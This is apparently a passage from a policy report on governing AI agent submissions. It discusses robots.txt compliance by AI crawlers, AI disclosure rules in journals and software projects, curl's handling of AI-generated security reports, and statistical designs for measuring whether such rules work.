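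The results suggest that institutions should ask operators for specific statements. An operator who has told an agent to get as many changes merged as possible can easily confirm that the work is "good". To falsely confirm that they personally ran the tests on a certain date, they would have to lie explicitly, which fewer people seem willing to do.

Delegation can also make people behave better, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports for a game where a group has to cooperate to avoid a shared loss. The die-roll game measures how willing people are to cheat through a machine when there is no penalty, so it doesn't show whether a penalty would stop them.

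### What operators do when the rules change

The best field experiment on operators concerns web crawlers, programs that automatically visit and download pages. Websites can publish a file called robots.txt that states which pages crawlers may visit, but crawlers can ignore it. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues changed this file every two weeks on a busy website at their university. They first left the site almost fully open, then asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, restricted most of them to one section, and finally banned most of them from the whole site.

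Average compliance was 62% with the delay, 31% with the restriction to one section and 26% with the full ban. These figures aren't fully comparable, because Kim and colleagues measured compliance differently for each rule and many crawlers were already leaving 30 seconds between pages. The differences between operators are more informative. During the full ban, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, OpenAI's GPTBot and Amazon's Amazonbot complied completely, while PerplexityBot complied in 20% of its visits and automated browsers with no known owner complied in about 1%.

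A published rule may therefore be enough for some well-known companies but does almost nothing to stop anonymous operators. Applebot, however, complied with the ban in only 4% of visits, although Apple promises to respect such files. Some of those visits may have come from other crawlers using its name. PPC Land (2026) reported that, in the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers in Europe reached pages that the site had told them not to visit. The figure comes from TollBit, a company that sells bot monitoring.

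Disclosure rules have had little visible effect in academic publishing. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) reports that about 70% of 5,114 journals had a policy on AI, and nearly all of these policies allowed authors to use AI if they disclosed it. AI-written text increased equally fast in journals with and without a policy. Most policies permit such text, so the increase alone doesn't mean they failed. But only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed any use of AI, and in early 2025 estimated use was about 40 times disclosed use.

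The share of papers with a disclosure rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. He and Bu suggest that policies may have helped, but *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that their analysis can't establish this. Two-thirds of the disclosures appeared in journals with a policy, which is about what one would expect if policies made no difference and papers were spread evenly across journals. He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to have an effect.

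Software projects have adopted many AI rules without measuring their effects. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found 281 AI policies, mostly among the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, and 48.8% of them require disclosure. The most common defences against low-quality work are closing pull requests quickly, banning users and prohibiting fully autonomous agents. Researchers could use the collection to study the effects of these rules, but it doesn't show which rules work.

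*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes how Stenberg added a question about AI use to curl's security report form. People answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting to AI use. Banned reporters could create a new account the next day. Publicly shaming people helped somewhat, but not enough to stop the bad reports.

The effect of ending curl's payments for security reports is harder to judge, because the project changed its reporting platform at the same time. Reports fell sharply at first. Curl returned to the old platform on March 1, and Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of March 13, 2026, that it was far too early for definite conclusions. Both the quality and volume of reports later rose. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg writes that people from more than 25 other projects told him they had seen the same trend, which supports his view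 that better tools were the main cause.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how entry fees affect submissions from agents. Stenberg explains on his blog that he decided against a fee for curl because handling international payments and refunds takes work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. The case for fees and bonds therefore rests on theory and on games such as those in *CoopEval*.

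### Whether people are too harsh on agents

Karpus and colleagues (2021) found in experiments that people exploited cooperative machines more than cooperative humans. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a survey of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to act more selfishly when computer players were present. It also cites a study in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person.

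*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* concludes that people exploit machines in some cultures but not in others. It also notes that machines can get people to cooperate when people don't know whether they are dealing with a machine or a human. So being told which one they are dealing with seems to affect how people behave.

Most agents act for someone, so exploiting them can hurt people, even though exploiting a program in an experiment may not. If a seller sends worse goods when an agent places the order than when the buyer does, the buyer still receives them. Harsh treatment can also weaken the incentive to supervise agents. In the earlier example with b = 4c and δ = 7/8, the highest safe g was 0.51 if the institution cooperated after 80% of good acts. If reviewers' dislike of agents lowers that rate to 60%, the highest safe g falls to 0.31.

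Reviewers can be too trusting as well. In May 2025, someone sent curl a detailed report of a flaw, with output from a debugging tool. By his own account, Stenberg spent far too much time on it before he found that the output was fake and the function it described didn't exist. A reviewer could easily be unfair to work labelled as AI-generated and still believe a polished report without a label.

An institution can test whether reviewers treat AI-labeled submissions unfairly by hiding the label. Operators would still disclose their use of AI, but a coordinator would remove the label from a random half of low-risk submissions before passing them to reviewers. If reviewers accept 60% of submissions without the label and 45% with it, the label must have made the difference, since the two halves are equally good on average. A second, more careful review of a few submissions from each half could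 then show whether reviewers were too harsh with the label or too lenient without it.

### Figures to collect before and after a change

An institution should start collecting figures at least a few months before it changes its policy, because it can't reconstruct most of them later.

| Figure | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Good submissions lost | Review a random sample of those that the rule turned away | Some people never submit because of the rule |
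| Harm | Count the hours spent repairing accepted work, over the same period after each acceptance | One serious case can outweigh hundreds of small ones |
| Reviewer hours | Include time for questions, appeals and enforcement | A rule can save reading time but take as long to enforce |
| Returns under new names | Compare suspicious new accounts after bans with those in ordinary weeks | A careful operator won't look suspicious |
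| Human newcomers | Count first-time contributors and how many return | Fewer people may come for unrelated reasons |

The acceptance rate alone can make a bad rule look good. Take the project that gains 3 hours from each sound submission and loses 1 hour on each careless one. It receives 60 sound and 40 careless submissions a month, for a net gain of 140 hours. Suppose a new rule turns away 25 of each. The sound share rises from 60% to 70%, and reviewers will probably notice that the queue is better, but the project's net gain falls to 90 hours a month.

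To find out how much good work a rule turns away, the project has to review a sample of the submissions it rejected. Suppose it refuses 200 submissions unread, then reviews 40 of them at random and finds that 16 were sound. The best estimate is that the rule turned away 80 sound submissions, and the true number is probably between about 53 and 107. Suppose also that the rule saves time only if fewer than a quarter of the rejected submissions, or 50, are sound. Even the low end of the range is above 50, so the project should loosen the rule.

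Returns under new names are harder to count, but even a rough estimate is useful. Suppose a project bans 20 accounts, and in the next two weeks 14 new accounts work on the same issues in a similar style, compared with the usual four. About ten of the banned operators, or half, have probably come back. If half come back and the project trusts newcomers, the highest safe rate of forgiveness in the earlier example falls from 0.71 to 0.43.

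### Separating the policy's effect from better models

If the models improve at the same time as the policy changes, an institution can't isolate the policy's effect by comparing figures from before and after, even good ones, as curl's experience illustrates. It needs a comparison group that is exposed to the new models but not subject to the new rule.

An organisation with 12 repositories could introduce a rule in three more of them, chosen at random, each month. After two months, it can compare the six that have the rule with the six that don't. Suppose the share of bad submissions has fallen from 40% to 25% in the repositories with the rule and from 40% to 30% in the others. The share fell ten percentage points without the rule, so the rule accounts for only about five of the 15 points in the first group.

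Operators might also respond to the rule by moving to the repositories that don't have it yet. This would make the rule look more effective than it is, because the comparison group would receive more bad submissions. The organisation should therefore check whether bad submissions have fallen across all 12 repositories, since an unchanged total would mean the rule had only moved them.

Applying the rule to a random half of accounts would be simpler, but an operator who got the stricter version could open another account and hope for the milder one. This design would also miss one of the policy's main effects, changing who decides to submit.

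Operators also need time to notice a new rule. On the sites that Kim and colleagues studied, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked robots.txt at least once a week. An organisation should therefore announce the rule clearly and leave out the first few weeks when it measures the effect.

Warnings need a separate test, because an operator's results tend to improve after a bad run even without a warning. If an operator's agents usually go wrong in 5% of acts, but four of their last 40 acts were bad, the operator was unlucky, and the next 40 will contain only two bad acts on average. If a project sent a warning in between, it would seem to have halved the number of bad acts. To find out whether warnings work, the project could send them in a random half of minor cases and close the submission with only the usual explanation in the other half.

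The institution can use a copy of its system to test how agents react to the policy. It would give an old and a new model the same tasks, once with the old policy in view and once with the new one, and count the bad submissions in each of the four combinations. This separates the effect of the policy text from the effect of the model. The institution can repeat the test whenever a major model comes out. The test doesn't show how operators would respond, because it doesn't include them.

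Most projects are too small to run a reliable trial alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in bad submissions from 40% to 30%, a trial needs about 350 submissions with the rule and 350 without it, and more if many come from the same operators. Detecting a fall in adversarial submissions from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 submissions in each group. Since a typical repository gets only one or two agent pull requests in three months, projects would have to pool their results.

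A small project can still check whether its rule is much too strict by reading ten randomly chosen submissions that the rule turned away. Finding six or more sound ones would suggest that it is. If the rule were only breaking even, with a quarter of all rejected submissions sound, that would happen only about 2% of the time.
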